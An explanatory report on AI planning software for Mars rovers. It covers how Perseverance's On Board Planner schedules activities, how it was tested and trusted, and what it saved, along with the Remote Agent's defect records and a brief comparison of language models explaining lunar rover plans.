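This does not make Claude a poor choice for the task, because much of what makes a route safe is harder to write down than a rule about the arm and the wheels. On the climb out of Jezero Crater, Perseverance's operators expected an easy drive up a slope of 15 to 20 degrees, because it looked like ground that both Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed. Maimone and colleagues report that the wheels had very little grip and numerous drives stopped early. The operators had to try other routes and drive across the slope or backwards before the rover reached the top.

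A human rover planner is therefore a fairer comparison for Claude than MAPGEN, because people also choose routes by judgement that they cannot fully reduce to rules. But their colleagues can question them and know how their earlier routes turned out. The most useful evidence about Claude would be a record, over many routes, of how often engineers changed its routes and how serious the changes were, along with the same record for routes drawn by people.

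Checking a proposal works best when the checker has information the proposer lacked, as the rover planners did with the sand ripples. If the simulation had used only the orbital data Claude had already seen, it could have failed to show them too. Some hazards, such as poor grip, may not show up in any picture, so the rover needs its own limits on slipping, no matter who chooses the waypoints.

A language model can also explain a route that other software has chosen. Ho, Adang and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026), using a simulated mission based on VIPER, a NASA rover designed to look for ice near a pole of the Moon. A conventional planner chose the drilling sites and the route from an explicit model of speeds, obstacles and deadlines. The language model answered scientists' questions by looking up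 the planner's results or rerunning the planner under different conditions, but it could not override the planner.

This could answer the kind of question MAPGEN's users had asked about what they would have to give up to fit in another observation. In one example, the original plan took 20.15 of the 24 hours allowed. Adding two sites raised this to 21.7 hours, and forcing the rover to visit the sites in a different order raised it to 24.45, which was too long. A scientist can understand that comparison without reading a chain of constraints.

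The explanations were not always right. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the assistant, 90.9% of answers were faithful to the planner's results, compared with 26.7% when the same model had no access to the planner or the mission documents. With Claude Opus 4.8, 65.3% were faithful. Another language model graded the answers in both cases. Even at the higher rate, about one answer in eleven would misreport the plan, so an operator preparing for an approval meeting would still have to check the answers against the planner's output.

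## How does Perseverance's onboard planner work, and what has it gained?

Perseverance's On Board Planner schedules activities that people have chosen and revises the schedule about 16 times a sol. In its first year, it saved about 10% of the electricity the rover's generator produced, although roughly half of that saving went unused. JPL calls the combination of the onboard software and its ground tools Simple Planner.

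### Why fixed times leave a rover idle

Before October 2023, Perseverance used master sequences that fixed a start time and a latest end time for each activity. In an example from Connell and colleagues, a cleanup command ends the drive by 15:10:21, and the pictures are scheduled for about nine minutes after that. Even if the drive finished at 14:20, the rover would wait an hour to take them.

Perseverance uses energy even while it waits. Its radioisotope generator charges the battery slowly and steadily, but just being awake uses more power than the generator supplies, according to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025). The rover therefore naps during the day to save energy.

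Operators also had to predict how cold the motors and instruments would be, because most need heating before use. They planned for a cold day, so on an ordinary day the hardware warmed up early and the heaters kept it warm until the fixed start time.

All this caution went into the forecast of battery charge, which could rule out work that the rover had the energy to do. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) gives an example from sol 1170 of the Curiosity mission, where operators dropped an activity by the rover's mineral analysis instrument and shortened its weather observations to keep the predicted charge above the limit.

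Caution did not prevent every failure either. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, by Verma, Maimone and colleagues, reports eight occasions between sols 142 and 777 when activities failed because the part of the rover they needed was still too cold at the time the ground team had predicted it would be ready.

### What people specify

The planner replaces the fixed times with a file that describes each activity:

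- its expected duration, energy use and data volume;
- the range of times in which it may start;
- its dependence on other activities, such as pictures that must wait until a drive has succeeded;
- the heating it needs;
- whether it is mandatory or optional.

Operators also set a minimum battery charge for the whole plan and a "handover" charge that the rover should have when the next plan takes over. The planner cannot move the radio passes, so it has to work around them.

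Choosing the time ranges was difficult. One entry can group several observations, each with its own range, and at first the ground software allowed only the times common to all of them. Hypothetical ranges of 11:00–14:00 and 13:00–16:00, for example, would leave only 13:00–14:00. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, recall that this felt "draconian" and that the science teams were willing to accept a looser rule. They add that users already knew what they wanted, and the hard part was getting them to say so in advance.

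### Placing activities without backtracking

The planner finds a time for one activity, then moves on to the next. It begins with the range of start times that the operators allowed and removes any that would break a dependency. It then checks projected timelines of, for example, total power use and battery charge, and removes any start times at which the activity would exceed a limit.

In an invented example, a 20-minute set of pictures may start between 13:00 and 16:00, but only after a drive that should end at 14:00. Another activity runs from 14:30 to 15:00 and uses too much power for the rover to take the pictures at the same time. The pictures can therefore start from 14:00 to 14:10 or from 15:00 to 16:00, and the planner would normally choose 14:00.

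Once the planner has placed an activity, it does not reconsider that choice until it next builds a schedule. This can exclude an activity that would have fitted. For example, a survey might need the camera mast for 20 minutes and be free to start at any time from 12:00 to 15:00. If the planner puts it at 12:00, and the next request is a sky observation that also needs the mast and must start between 12:00 and 12:10, the observation will not fit. The Remote Agent's planner could have backtracked and moved the survey.

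Perseverance's engineers gave up backtracking to save computing time. The planner runs on a 133 MHz processor that it shares with about 90 other tasks, including the software that steers the rover. Gaines reports that building a schedule took six seconds on average in the first year, compared with 50 to 90 minutes for the Remote Agent. The comparison is a little unfair because the Remote Agent had a much slower processor and far more to work out. A planner that never backtracks also cannot thrash, and its simpler search helped engineers prove that it always finishes.

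The planner's running time still grows with the number of activities. In Chien's formula, the highest term grows with the cube of that number, so doubling it could make the planner take up to eight times as long. Gaines describes limiting this by having the planner consider a restricted set of activities and take more from a waiting list as others finish.

Operators can usually see a problem like the missing sky observation before they send the plan, because their ground scheduler, Copilot, uses the same algorithms as the onboard planner. They can then narrow the survey's range to leave room for the observation.

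### Heating, battery charge and sleep

Gaines calls heating "by far the most complicated part" of the planner. For each activity that needs heating, the planner schedules preheating and then enough heat to keep the hardware warm until the activity ends. Preheating takes longer in the cold morning than later in the day, so rescheduling an activity changes how much energy it needs.

To keep the calculation manageable, the planner divides the sol into intervals of, for example, 15 minutes and treats the temperature as constant within each one. It looks up the preheating time in a table. An earlier design searched for this time numerically, but a table lookup takes a fixed amount of time and is certain to finish.

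Activities that use the same heated part of the rover can share preheating if they are scheduled close together. Otherwise, the planner has to decide whether to keep the part warm or heat it again later. Some heaters can run while the rover sleeps, but others need its computer awake. At some hours a part is warm enough to need no heating, and at others it is too cold for the heaters to warm it enough.

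To manage energy, the planner projects the battery's charge forward from an estimate of its current level. Activities lower the projected charge, and sleep lets it rise. The planner rejects any start time that would take the charge below the minimum or leave too little at handover. It then decides when the rover should sleep and wake. If the battery is nearly full, it can schedule extra waking time to use surplus power.

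Even so, the planner doesn't make the schedule as efficient as possible. Hazelrig and colleagues teach operators to expect that nine times out of ten an activity will start as early as they have allowed, even if waiting would save energy. The ground tools can automatically narrow the range of allowed start times to steer the planner towards one that uses less energy.

Some of the old margin also remains. A heated activity whose start time can shift by less than 15 minutes could miss its start window if heating took longer than expected. The ground software therefore adds a helper activity that wakes the rover and starts the heating 20 minutes earlier, which uses extra energy.

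### What makes the schedule change?

The planner builds a new schedule when:

- a new plan takes effect;
- the rover wakes up;
- an activity fails, or the rover aborts or refuses it;
- an activity ends earlier or later than scheduled by more than a set amount;
- a timer runs out, which happens about once an hour while the rover is awake.

A separate program, the plan controller, carries out the schedule and checks it about once a second. If the rover is idle, the controller can start the next activity early. If an activity is not ready at its scheduled time, for instance because a motor is still cold, the controller delays it. If the delay grows too long, the controller cancels the activity, which leads to a new schedule. The controller can handle small departures from the schedule by itself, so the planner interrupts other software less often.

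On sol 1250, near the coldest time of the Martian year, part of the robotic arm took nearly 30 minutes longer to warm up than expected from either the ground models or past experience. Verma and colleagues write that the old system would have started moving the arm on schedule and the activity would have failed. The onboard software waited until the arm was warm, so both the arm activity and a later drive went ahead. This saved the team two planning cycles of recovery work.

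### A drive that ends early

The numbers in this example are invented. At 12:00 the battery is at 90%. It loses 15 percentage points an hour while the rover drives, loses six an hour while the rover is awake but not driving, and gains three an hour while the rover sleeps. These rates include heating. The charge must be at least 62% at 17:00, when the next plan takes over.

Operators ask for three activities. A drive should take two hours, pictures afterwards should take 30 minutes, and an optional movie of the sky should take 20. The camera mast needs an estimated 20 minutes of preheating.

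| | Fixed times, drive ends early | Planner's first schedule | Planner's revised schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 12:00–13:20 | 12:00–14:00 | 12:00–13:20 |
| Mast preheating | 14:00–14:20 | 13:40–14:00 | 13:20–13:35 |
| Pictures | 14:20–14:50 | 14:00–14:30 | 13:35–14:05 |
| Optional movie | Not in the plan | Left out | 14:05–14:25 |
| Sleep | 14:50–17:00 | 14:30–17:00 | 14:25–17:00 |
| Charge at 17:00 | 67.5% | 64.5% | 71.3% |

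The first schedule leaves out the movie because it would reduce the final charge to 61.5%, just below the limit. The drive then ends 40 minutes early with the battery at 70%, which is enough of a change to make the planner build a new schedule:

1. The pictures depend only on the drive, so they can now start as soon as the mast is warm.
2. The mast is warmer than predicted and needs only 15 minutes of preheating.
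3. The planner projects the charge again and finds that the movie now fits.
4. The rover goes to sleep at 14:25, five minutes earlier than in the first schedule.

With fixed times, the rover would have stayed awake for an hour between the drive and the pictures. The planner lets it do one more activity and still finish with more charge.

### Activities or goals?

In this example, people chose the drive, the pictures and the movie, and wrote the command sequence for each. The planner scheduled these activities, the mast heating and the rover's sleep, and determined whether there was enough energy for the movie. Even a mandatory activity won't run if the planner finds no valid time for it, but the planner has no authority to judge that another activity would be more useful.

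Perseverance's planner has a narrower job than the Remote Agent's planner, which derived activities from goals. Operators cannot ask Perseverance's planner to find out whether a rock contains organic compounds and leave it to choose the instruments. If a drive fails, the planner cancels the work that depended on it and saves the energy, but people decide what to try next.

The battery limits are the closest thing to a goal in the plan, since operators specify a charge to maintain and the planner works out how to maintain it. But these limits only restrict the useful work, and the planner has no comparable statement of what that work should achieve.

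### Optional activities

Optional activities give the planner its only real choice about what the rover does. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) describes them as "nice to have" activities that run if time and energy allow. Engineers also planned to check whether there was room for the data, but dropped the check because the benefit would have been too small.

Chien reports an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, starting at sol 1319, in which 96% of optional activities ran successfully. They added about 7.7% to the rover's other activities.

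The high success rate suggests that the ground forecasts were still too cautious. Hazelrig and colleagues explain that the ground tools do not count optional activities against the predicted energy, so operators can get around the forecast by labeling an activity optional. Many of these activities would have exceeded the ground's energy limits if they had been mandatory, yet the rover nearly always had enough energy for them. With accurate forecasts, operators could have made some of them mandatory from the start.

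The 7.7% is also a count of activities that ignores their scientific value, so a short movie may count as much as a long measurement. Some of the benefit came from better timing. For example, an optional dust devil movie ran two hours earlier than planned, at a time of day when the rover was more likely to see dust devils.

### How much has the planner been used?

By 25 September 2025, according to Chien, the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols. It had built or revised its schedule 10,688 times and run 11,864 activities requested by people. During those plans the rover drove 17.4 km, took more than 105,000 images and collected eight rock cores. One core, Sapphire Canyon, contains possible signs of ancient microbial life. In a later talk, Chien (2026) puts the totals at more than 400 plans and 700 sols by December 2025.

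These figures show that the planner became the normal way to run the rover and that operators kept using it despite its few software faults. They don't measure the planner's benefit, because Perseverance would also have driven, taken pictures and drilled rocks under the old system.

According to Gaines, the planner ran more than 22,000 activities in the first year, of which people had requested only about 7,000. The rest were presumably supporting activities, such as heating, that the planner added so that people didn't have to.

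### Energy saved and energy wasted

Verma and colleagues report that, in the first year, shorter waking periods and less heating saved about 10% of the energy the generator produced. Much of the generator's output goes to essentials such as the rover's core electronics, survival heating and radio passes. The saving was more than 20% of the energy left for other work.

The rover wasted about half of the saving, or 5% of the generator's output, because the battery could not store it. The wasted energy was more than twice what Perseverance used for driving in the same period. Of 45 weekend plans, each covering three sols, 35 ended with the battery above 90% and only one ended below 80%.

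Part of the reason was that people still chose the activities from cautious forecasts. Over the year, the rover's lowest charge was more than 12 percentage points above the permitted minimum, enough for almost two hours of driving. The planner could save energy during a plan, but if nobody had asked for more work, it could only let the rover sleep. A longer list of optional activities would help, as would letting a drive continue until the battery neared its limit.

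Operators tried something close to this once in the first year, planning a weekend drive that could have covered nearly 800 metres over two sols. The drive failed on the first sol, before the rover began steering itself. Verma and colleagues expect that the rover should be able to drive much more than a kilometre in a weekend.

### Longer drives and faster recovery

The planner increased driving distance by starting drives earlier and sometimes letting them run later. It typically added tens of metres, and at most 75, to a drive in which the rover steered itself. Verma and colleagues put the total at nearly 800 metres between October 2023 and September 2024. Perseverance had driven more than 20 km by sol 896 and just under 30 km by sol 1265, so the extra distance was roughly 8% or more of its driving during that year. Difficult ground prevented long drives for much of the period, and the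 gain might have been larger on easier terrain.

The savings were greatest when something failed. On sols 942 and 947, faults stopped the rover while it was collecting a rock sample. The planner cancelled the remaining heating and waking time, saving about 1,000 watt-hours each time, or nearly 40% of the battery's charge. The team tried again on sol 949 and succeeded, and the same weekend plan had enough energy for a drive of more than 300 metres.

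Verma and colleagues estimate that with fixed times the rover would have needed a sol to recharge after the first fault, which would have pushed the second attempt into the weekend. Recovering from the second fault would then have taken three more weekday planning cycles. This is good evidence of a benefit because we can trace each step from the saved energy to the earlier attempt. But two failures so close together are unusual, so we can't infer from this case how much time the planner saves in an ordinary week.

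Some gains are harder to measure. SHERLOC, an instrument that detects organic compounds, works best within a certain temperature range, and the old heating times often left it too warm. Gaines reports that the planner has improved SHERLOC's measurements but does not say by how much. The team on Earth also works faster, taking less than six hours on average to plan a single sol by March 2025, against an original target of five, but the new ground tools probably account for much of that improvement.

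### Did the results match the forecasts?

In 2023, before the planner entered use, its engineers expected it to reduce energy use by up to 20% and to complete some campaigns in 25% fewer sols. The first-year energy saving was 10% of the generator's total output, or slightly over 20% of the energy available for optional work. Since "up to 20%" describes the best case, an average of 10% would be a reasonable result.

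There is no similar test of the 25%. Chien considers shorter campaigns more valuable than optional activities, because a rover that does not have to stop to recharge can start its next main task sooner. Verma and colleagues agree that the planner has probably shortened some campaigns, but say it is nearly impossible to work out what the rover would have done under the old system. Each sol's results affect what people plan for the next, so a single extra recharge could have changed everything after it.

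According to an older forecast, the planner would shorten the rover's main mission by about 70 sols. That is about 7% of the planned length, which Moffi and colleagues give as one and a half Martian years, or roughly 1,000 sols. Perseverance was already in its extended mission when the planner took over on sol 934, so the forecast was never tested.

Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a paper's finding that the planner has raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%. This is plausible because earlier starts and faster recovery should add to the 7.7% from optional activities. How reliable the figure is depends on the baseline. If the baseline was Perseverance's earlier sols, the figure would also reflect changes in the terrain and the team's growing experience. Comparing against ground forecasts would tend to exaggerate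 the gain, because operators deliberately made those forecasts conservative.

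## How was Perseverance's planner tested and accepted?

Perseverance's engineers kept the On Board Planner simple enough to analyse and left out features whose benefits did not justify the extra testing. They spent two years testing it, tried it three times on Mars and trained more than 150 people before it took over in October 2023. Some activities have failed since then, but none of the reported faults made operators go back to the old master sequences.

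### Designing for verification

The developers worked out a formula for the amount of computing the planner might need. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, give it in full. Its largest term simplifies to

(8 + 128(1 + p)³) n³

where n is the number of activities and p is the number of preheats. Going from no preheats to one makes this term almost eight times larger, about the same effect as doubling the number of activities.

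Heating also made it harder to show that the planner would always finish. The time needed to warm a motor depends on when heating starts, but the planner knows only when the motor has to be ready. If heating that starts at time s takes d(s) minutes, the planner has to find an s for which s + d(s) equals the required time. The early design used root-finding, which solves such equations by repeated guesses. The developers replaced it with an inverted table, as in this invented example:

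| Motor ready at | Start heating at | Heating time |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 09:00 | 60 minutes |
| 10:15 | 09:30 | 45 minutes |
| 10:30 | 10:00 | 30 minutes |

The planner looks up 10:15 in this table and reads off 09:30. If the table were arranged by starting time, the planner would have to guess by trying several rows, and the guessing might never end.

The developers could then prove that the algorithm terminates by showing that its number of steps has an upper limit. The planner considers a limited number of activities, checks each against a limited number of time intervals and timelines, and never returns to an activity it has placed.

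The proof shows that every planning run ends, but not that the schedule will include every activity or that the heating table is right. It also doesn't set a limit in seconds, because other tasks can interrupt the planner. Engineers estimated that a run would take less than 30 seconds, with 60 as the upper estimate, and added a throttle to keep frequent runs from holding up other software.

The proof also covers only the algorithm, not the 45,000 lines of code that Gaines counts in the flight version. For the code, engineers relied on reviews, coding rules, and tools that look for programming errors. Parjan and Gaines also list model checking among the methods the rover's software developers used. The Remote Agent's planner sometimes ran out of time, and its executive deadlocked. A proof that a scheduling algorithm terminates addresses only the first problem.

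The cost of testing also determined how the planner allows for its own running time. Time passes while the planner works, so it must not give an activity a start time that will have passed before the schedule is ready. It therefore leaves a fixed period at the start of each new schedule, called the commit window, in which it cannot place new activities. The window has to be long enough for a slow run, which wastes time when the run is quick.

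Engineers built a model that predicted how long each planner run would take from the number of activities, the expected heating and the length of the previous run. The planner could have used it to shorten the window. The engineers decided the gain was too small to justify the extra code and testing, partly because the plan controller could already start activities early if the planner finished ahead of time.

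*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) lists several other features that the flight software supports but the mission will not switch on. One would let an activity such as a drive expand until time or energy ran out. Another would let the planner choose between versions of an activity that need more or fewer resources. In 2024, Parjan and Gaines still expected the second release to include expanding activities.

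### Testing one capability at a time

The test campaign began in October 2021, and most tests for the first release took place in spring 2022. The main difficulty was the number of schedules the planner could produce, because it keeps revising its schedule and small differences in temperature or activity duration can change the result.

The testers mainly checked individual capabilities, such as handing over from one plan to the next, managing energy and waking the rover. They also tested the planner's connections with six critical parts of the rover's software: command sequencing, waking and shutdown, heating, battery charge estimates, radio passes and fault protection. Engineers checked each proposed set of tests for gaps before running it, then reviewed the results before counting them as evidence that the planner met a requirement.

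| Testbed | What was real | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Plansim | The planner's software | Trying out new tests quickly |
| Workstation Testset | All the flight software | Most of the official tests, at six to eight times real time |
| Mission System Testbed | The flight software and flight computers | Tests of speed, and of heating while the rover sleeps |
| Vehicle System Testbed | A nearly identical rover on Earth | Driving, taking pictures and other complete activities |

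Like the Remote Agent team, Perseverance's engineers ran most of their tests on the faster, less realistic testbeds, but they also had a complete rover to try the planner on before using it on Mars.

One test described by Parjan and Gaines involved five activities, A to E. Activity C could start only if A had succeeded and B had finished. D could start once C had finished or the planner had dropped it, and E depended on D in the same way. When the testers forced A to fail, the planner dropped C but kept D and E. The drive team wanted this arrangement because it keeps activities in order without letting one failure cancel everything after it.

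Another test covered an explicit condition that operators could easily misread if they didn't know how the software interpreted it. Activity B could start only if the planner had not scheduled activity X, and no activity called X existed. The software treats any condition on an activity as false if that activity is in neither the current plan nor the last two, so B could not start, although a reader would expect it to.

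### Converting plans from Mars

For more realistic tests, engineers took plans that Perseverance had carried out between sols 100 and 600 and converted them for the planner. They had records of how long the activities took, how warm the hardware was and how much charge the battery held. Plans from a long series of drives between sols 385 and 410 also let them estimate how much farther the rover might have gone with the planner in control.

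These scenarios made up less of Perseverance's testing than they had for EO-1 and IPEX, whose testers relied mainly on expected, extreme and randomly varied conditions. Reich and Chien argue that Perseverance was too complex, and its surroundings too variable, for scenarios alone to be enough.

The team also dropped a formal Monte Carlo campaign, which would have run plans many times with random variations. Reich and Chien explain that real plans and data had replaced it, though it would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing. Their explanation is only partly convincing. The real plans gave the testers realistic conditions, but operators had written them for fixed times, so they did not show how people would use the planner's freedom. With random variations, the team could also have estimated how often the planner would drop an important activity, much as the Remote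 Agent team had estimated how often its planner would fail.

### Faults found before flight

Parjan and Gaines report that the first campaign covered 154 requirements with 32 groups of tests. The team found 57 anomalies and resolved all of them. Reich and Chien report that by February 2025 the totals had reached 35 groups, 182 test cases and 59 problem reports.

Several of the critical anomalies involved heating. When the rover goes to sleep, another unit takes over control of some heaters from the main computer. If heating stops early, the software cannot determine how far the heat has spread through the hardware. Some parts are too cold to heat at certain hours. To test these cases, engineers gave the software false temperatures and altered the heating tables.

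The team fixed some anomalies in the code. For others, it introduced a flight rule that operators had to follow, as the Remote Agent team had done. After each code change, testers repeated the case that had exposed the problem and reran a large share of the earlier tests on the new software release.

### From half an hour to a full sol

Operators used the planner on a rover on Earth before trying it on Mars. In July 2022 they planned observations with cameras and other remote instruments. In November they went through a fuller cycle of planning, carrying out the plan, examining the results and planning again. This cycle included the first drive with the planner in control.

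Three trials on Mars followed between May and July 2023:

1. The planner controlled Perseverance for about 30 minutes. It started dummy activities early or late and stopped those that ran too long, but moved no mechanisms.
2. It managed radio passes, sleep, waking and heating, again with dummy activities.
3. It controlled the rover for a whole sol and carried out real science and engineering work.

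Waldram reports that all three trials succeeded. They were mainly meant to confirm that the software behaved on Mars as it had in tests. Engineers had prepared the plans well in advance, so the trials could not show whether operators could write such plans on an ordinary working day.

A readiness test from 2 to 14 August examined that directly. Operators used their normal tools, procedures and working hours, but also planned on days they would normally have had off. The rover on Earth carried out each plan, and its results became the starting point for the next. The team fully met all but one of its listed objectives. The one it met only in part covered heating that continued during the handover from one plan to the next.

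By then, more than 150 people had taken part in "flight school", seven live sessions in July with over ten hours of material. They learned how to plan with the new system, interpret its results and respond to faults. For about the first six months of use, a specialist called the OBP Chair helped each shift. The Chair checked the planner's files, explained its behaviour and reconstructed what the rover had done, until other engineers could take over these tasks.

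### Limiting the first plans

The planner's first release could start activities earlier or later but had to keep most of them in order. Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*, compare these plans to an accordion. If activities finished early, the schedule shortened and the rover could sleep sooner.

Ground software added constraints to every plan to preserve the order of activities and limit how far they could move. Connell and colleagues consider the extra development work worthwhile because it helped build trust while testing continued. The constraints also made the planner less useful, since the rover could save energy but had little freedom to use it the same day. Once operators were comfortable with the planner, removing these limits became the team's top priority, second only to urgent repairs.

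The team also wrote down its conditions for returning to master sequences. It would accept a ten-hour shift on the first day, but would reconsider if planning a single sol repeatedly took 8 to 8.5 hours. Too many workarounds, or an unresolved weakness in the software that checked commands, could also send it back. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the criterion for heating, which was that the team would probably go back "if thermal even so much as looks at us weirdly".

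### Predicting a schedule that may change

Operators get a likely schedule from Copilot, their ground scheduler. They then run the plan through SSim, a simulator built from the rover's flight software, to see how the rover might carry out and revise it.

SSim's predictions can still be wrong. Connell and colleagues explain that it uses predicted temperatures and battery charge, and that its simulated activities take different amounts of time from the real ones. As a result, SSim may reschedule at different times than the rover does.

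The developers originally wanted to simulate many possible days. In 2022 Gaines and colleagues described a prototype that varied the outcomes at random and another that displayed the results. The team later settled on simulating the most likely day and dealing with problems if they arose. Hazelrig and colleagues argue that one simulation is usually enough because the time windows, dependencies and limits in each plan restrict how the day can unfold. For example, a plan for a drive cannot turn into a plan for drilling.

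This is reasonable for the general layout of a day, but it can miss an activity that fits only if everything before it runs on time. The helper activities that start heating early protect against some of these cases. Operators can also give an activity a cutoff time so it cannot delay something more important.

Chien suggests that the software could also warn operators when a plan is fragile. If taking pictures before a drive might overrun and delay the drive past its latest start time, the software could recommend a cutoff time for the pictures. This is a proposal for a more general tool, because it would first need a model of how likely each activity is to overrun.

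### Explaining why an activity is missing

When Copilot leaves out an activity, operators can use a program called Crosscheck to find out why. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes how it works. In the earlier example, a sky observation must start between 12:00 and 12:10 but needs the camera mast, which a survey is using until 12:20. Suppose the survey is 11th in the order of scheduling and the observation is 16th.

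1. Crosscheck runs the scheduler with only the first eight activities and the observation. The observation fits, so the cause comes later.
2. It tries the first 12, and the observation no longer fits.
3. It tries the first ten, then the first 11, and finds that the 11th activity makes the difference.
4. It compares the times allowed by each constraint. The observation's window ends at 12:10 and the mast is busy until 12:20, so these two constraints leave no possible start time.

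An operator can then widen the observation's window or make the survey start later. If no two constraints conflict, Crosscheck looks for a conflict among three, then four, and so on. In realistic plans, it had never needed more than three. These short explanations are much easier to use than MAPGEN's, which could include hundreds of constraints.

Because the planner doesn't backtrack, adding activities in order usually shows a clear point at which another one stops fitting. A planner that kept rearranging its schedule would be harder to explain this way.

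The cause of an energy shortage is less clear because many activities may contribute. Crosscheck lists everything that used energy up to a chosen time, with the largest users first. In the 2020 version, the list could include activities from before the battery was last full, even though they could not have caused the shortage.

Agrawal and colleagues tested Crosscheck with its intended users every week while developing it. Users could usually tell what to change from its short notes alone, but some of its terms were unfamiliar to users without a scheduling background. The paper does not measure how often users found the right solution or how long it took them.

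Engineers use Crosscheck to understand the schedule made on Earth. To find out what happened on Mars, they use the rover's summary of each schedule, which includes its starting conditions. They can rerun the same scheduling code from those conditions and follow every step. Another tool fills in the actual times on a copy of the original plan, which people can use without studying the planner's records.

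### Faults in flight

Waldram counts 25 incident reports related to Simple Planner between October 2023 and early 2025, out of 159 for the whole mission. The count includes the ground tools and new procedures, and the team caught far more of the problems on Earth than on the rover. Six reports concerned activities that failed:

| Cause | Share of the six reports |
|---|---|
| Heating data prepared on the ground | 3.5 |
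| The planner's flight software | 1.5 |
| A ground process | 1 |

The two halves probably belong to one incident with two causes. The scripts that produced the new heating data were imperfect, so people had to review the data by hand, and the reviewers sometimes made mistakes.

Gaines, who counts incidents differently, reports five in the first year that involved flaws in the planner's software. In two of them, the mission lost at least one activity. In one, the planner failed to schedule an activity, and the software was only part of the cause. In the other, operators activated a plan in an unusual way through a relay spacecraft, which triggered a flaw that made the rover reject the plan file. In some other cases, the planner scheduled an activity later than expected.

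Two such incidents in more than 200 plans is a low rate for new software. Chien reported in September 2025 that the team had never returned to master sequences because of a fault. The team had used them during solar conjunction, when the Sun interferes with communication with Mars, and Hazelrig and colleagues say that safe mode and flight software updates also require them.

The team had written its criteria for going back before it started, and had said it would do so quickly over heating. Its decision to continue despite several heating incidents is good evidence that people who worked with the planner found it useful. It does not show that the planner caused no trouble, because the team could have tolerated a fault if the energy savings outweighed it or if it could work around the problem.

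### What did operators trust?

Readable constraints helped people accept the planner because they could decide how much freedom to give it. Engineers told scientists that the planner might change an observation's time, but only within limits the scientists set, and that it would not change the content. Scientists and operators had used some of these constraints since landing, and the full system of planning with them entered use on 25 August 2023, six weeks before the planner took control, so they could practise describing what they wanted while the rover still followed fixed times.

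The constraints were less helpful when something went wrong with heating. Hazelrig and colleagues write that the engineers' workarounds for limitations in the existing hardware and software reduced the safety margins in ways users could not see. The team also had three power models that did not fully match. The rover sometimes seemed to operators to violate the laws of physics. They could read an activity's time window correctly and still not know why the activity had failed.

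Other measures limited the damage a wrong schedule could do. Gaines explains that the software beneath the planner applies the same checks that protect the rover from human command errors, and engineers added new monitors for battery charge and faulty plans. The Remote Agent's flight team had similarly relied on being able to shut it down, but Perseverance's operators also needed to work with their planner every day.

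Waldram writes that trust was established once operators were used to the constraints, developers had checked that the ground software encoded them correctly, and the mission had gained time and energy, but nobody measured how much each contributed. Chien (*Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, 2022) likewise attributes trust in earlier autonomous spacecraft to analysis, testing, protections during flight and operating procedures.

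The order of events suggests that the project needed more than constraints to accept the planner. Operators could already read and write constraints in August 2023, but the project still wanted successful trials, a full rehearsal and a way to revert before giving the planner control. Even then, the project began with plans that kept most activities in their original order. Connell and colleagues recall that agreeing on the new process and earning people's trust were often harder than developing the software.

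## Which parts of these systems failed?

Almost all the published faults that disrupted work in flight were in the models, the executive, the software platform or the messages between programs, rather than in the goals. On the ground, the Remote Agent's planner had the most problem reports, many about its model or its search. The goal layer also had faults, but the defect records had no category for them.

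### The Remote Agent's problem reports

From April 1997 to April 1999, developers and testers filed 580 problem reports on the Remote Agent. Most described a bug or asked for a change in behaviour, and a few were only reminders. Bernard and colleagues give the number of reports for each part of the system.

| Part | Reports | Main kinds of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 233 | About 45% model, under 10% engine, the rest other |
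| Executive | 100 | Mostly other, then model |
| Livingstone | 85 | Fewest model and engine reports of the three programs |
| System as a whole | 77 | No breakdown |
| Simulators | 30 | No breakdown |
| Interface program | 22 | No breakdown |
| Communication | 22 | No breakdown |
| Others | 11 | No breakdown |

A "model" report called for a change to the Remote Agent's knowledge of Deep Space 1. An "engine" report concerned one of the general-purpose programs that reasoned with this knowledge. "Other" reports covered problems such as the format of files the programs exchanged, as well as reminders and requests outside the experiment's scope.

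Many of the planner's "model" reports were probably search problems rather than errors in how engineers had described the spacecraft. Bernard and colleagues say that for a year and a half after April 1997, the team changed the planner's model only to make the search more efficient, never because it had learned something new about the spacecraft. The thrashing that appeared in early 1999 must have counted as "model" or "other", because the last engine report on the planner dates from September 1998.

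Smith and colleagues classify 193 planner defects differently from the validation report: 51 produced incorrect plans, 33 prevented a plan within the time limit, 52 were in the interfaces and 57 were in the engine. The engine's share is 30%, at least three times the figure in the validation report. Neither paper explains the difference, but Smith and colleagues may have counted as engine defects some problems that the validation report put under "other". Because 51 defects produced incorrect plans, the team probably did not change the model only for speed.

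The main planner tests, which varied the goals and starting conditions, found 88% of the defects that led to an incorrect plan or no plan, but only half of those in the interfaces and the engine. The rest were found through 22 dedicated interface tests or incidentally during development.

Most of the problem reports about the executive concerned connecting it to the planner and Livingstone. Problems with the executive's models tended to appear each time the team moved to a more realistic testbed. The team was still changing these models between February and April 1999, because it had only just learned how the flight software worked in detail. The changes stayed within the executive and did not affect the planner's more abstract model. Livingstone was the most stable of the three programs, partly because its technology was mature and its task hardly changed.

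The number of reports did not reliably predict what would fail in flight. The executive's programming language caused very few reports, although the 1997 model-checking study had found concurrency errors in its code. The in-flight deadlock came from the executive's plan-execution code and had never appeared in a test, so nobody could have reported it.

### Why do the totals differ?

Nayak and colleagues write that the team found and fixed more than 800 bugs in six months of testing on the simpler testbeds. Havelund and colleagues report 100 to 200 bugs in 18 months of what appear to be the same kinds of test. These cannot be counts of the same thing, and neither matches the 580 formal reports.

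This is partly because developers often fixed bugs during integration without filing a report, so there could be more bugs than reports. Totals also depend on how testers group failures. Smith and colleagues point out that 50 failed planner tests could have 50 causes or just one, so the testers filed a single report for failures that seemed to share a cause.

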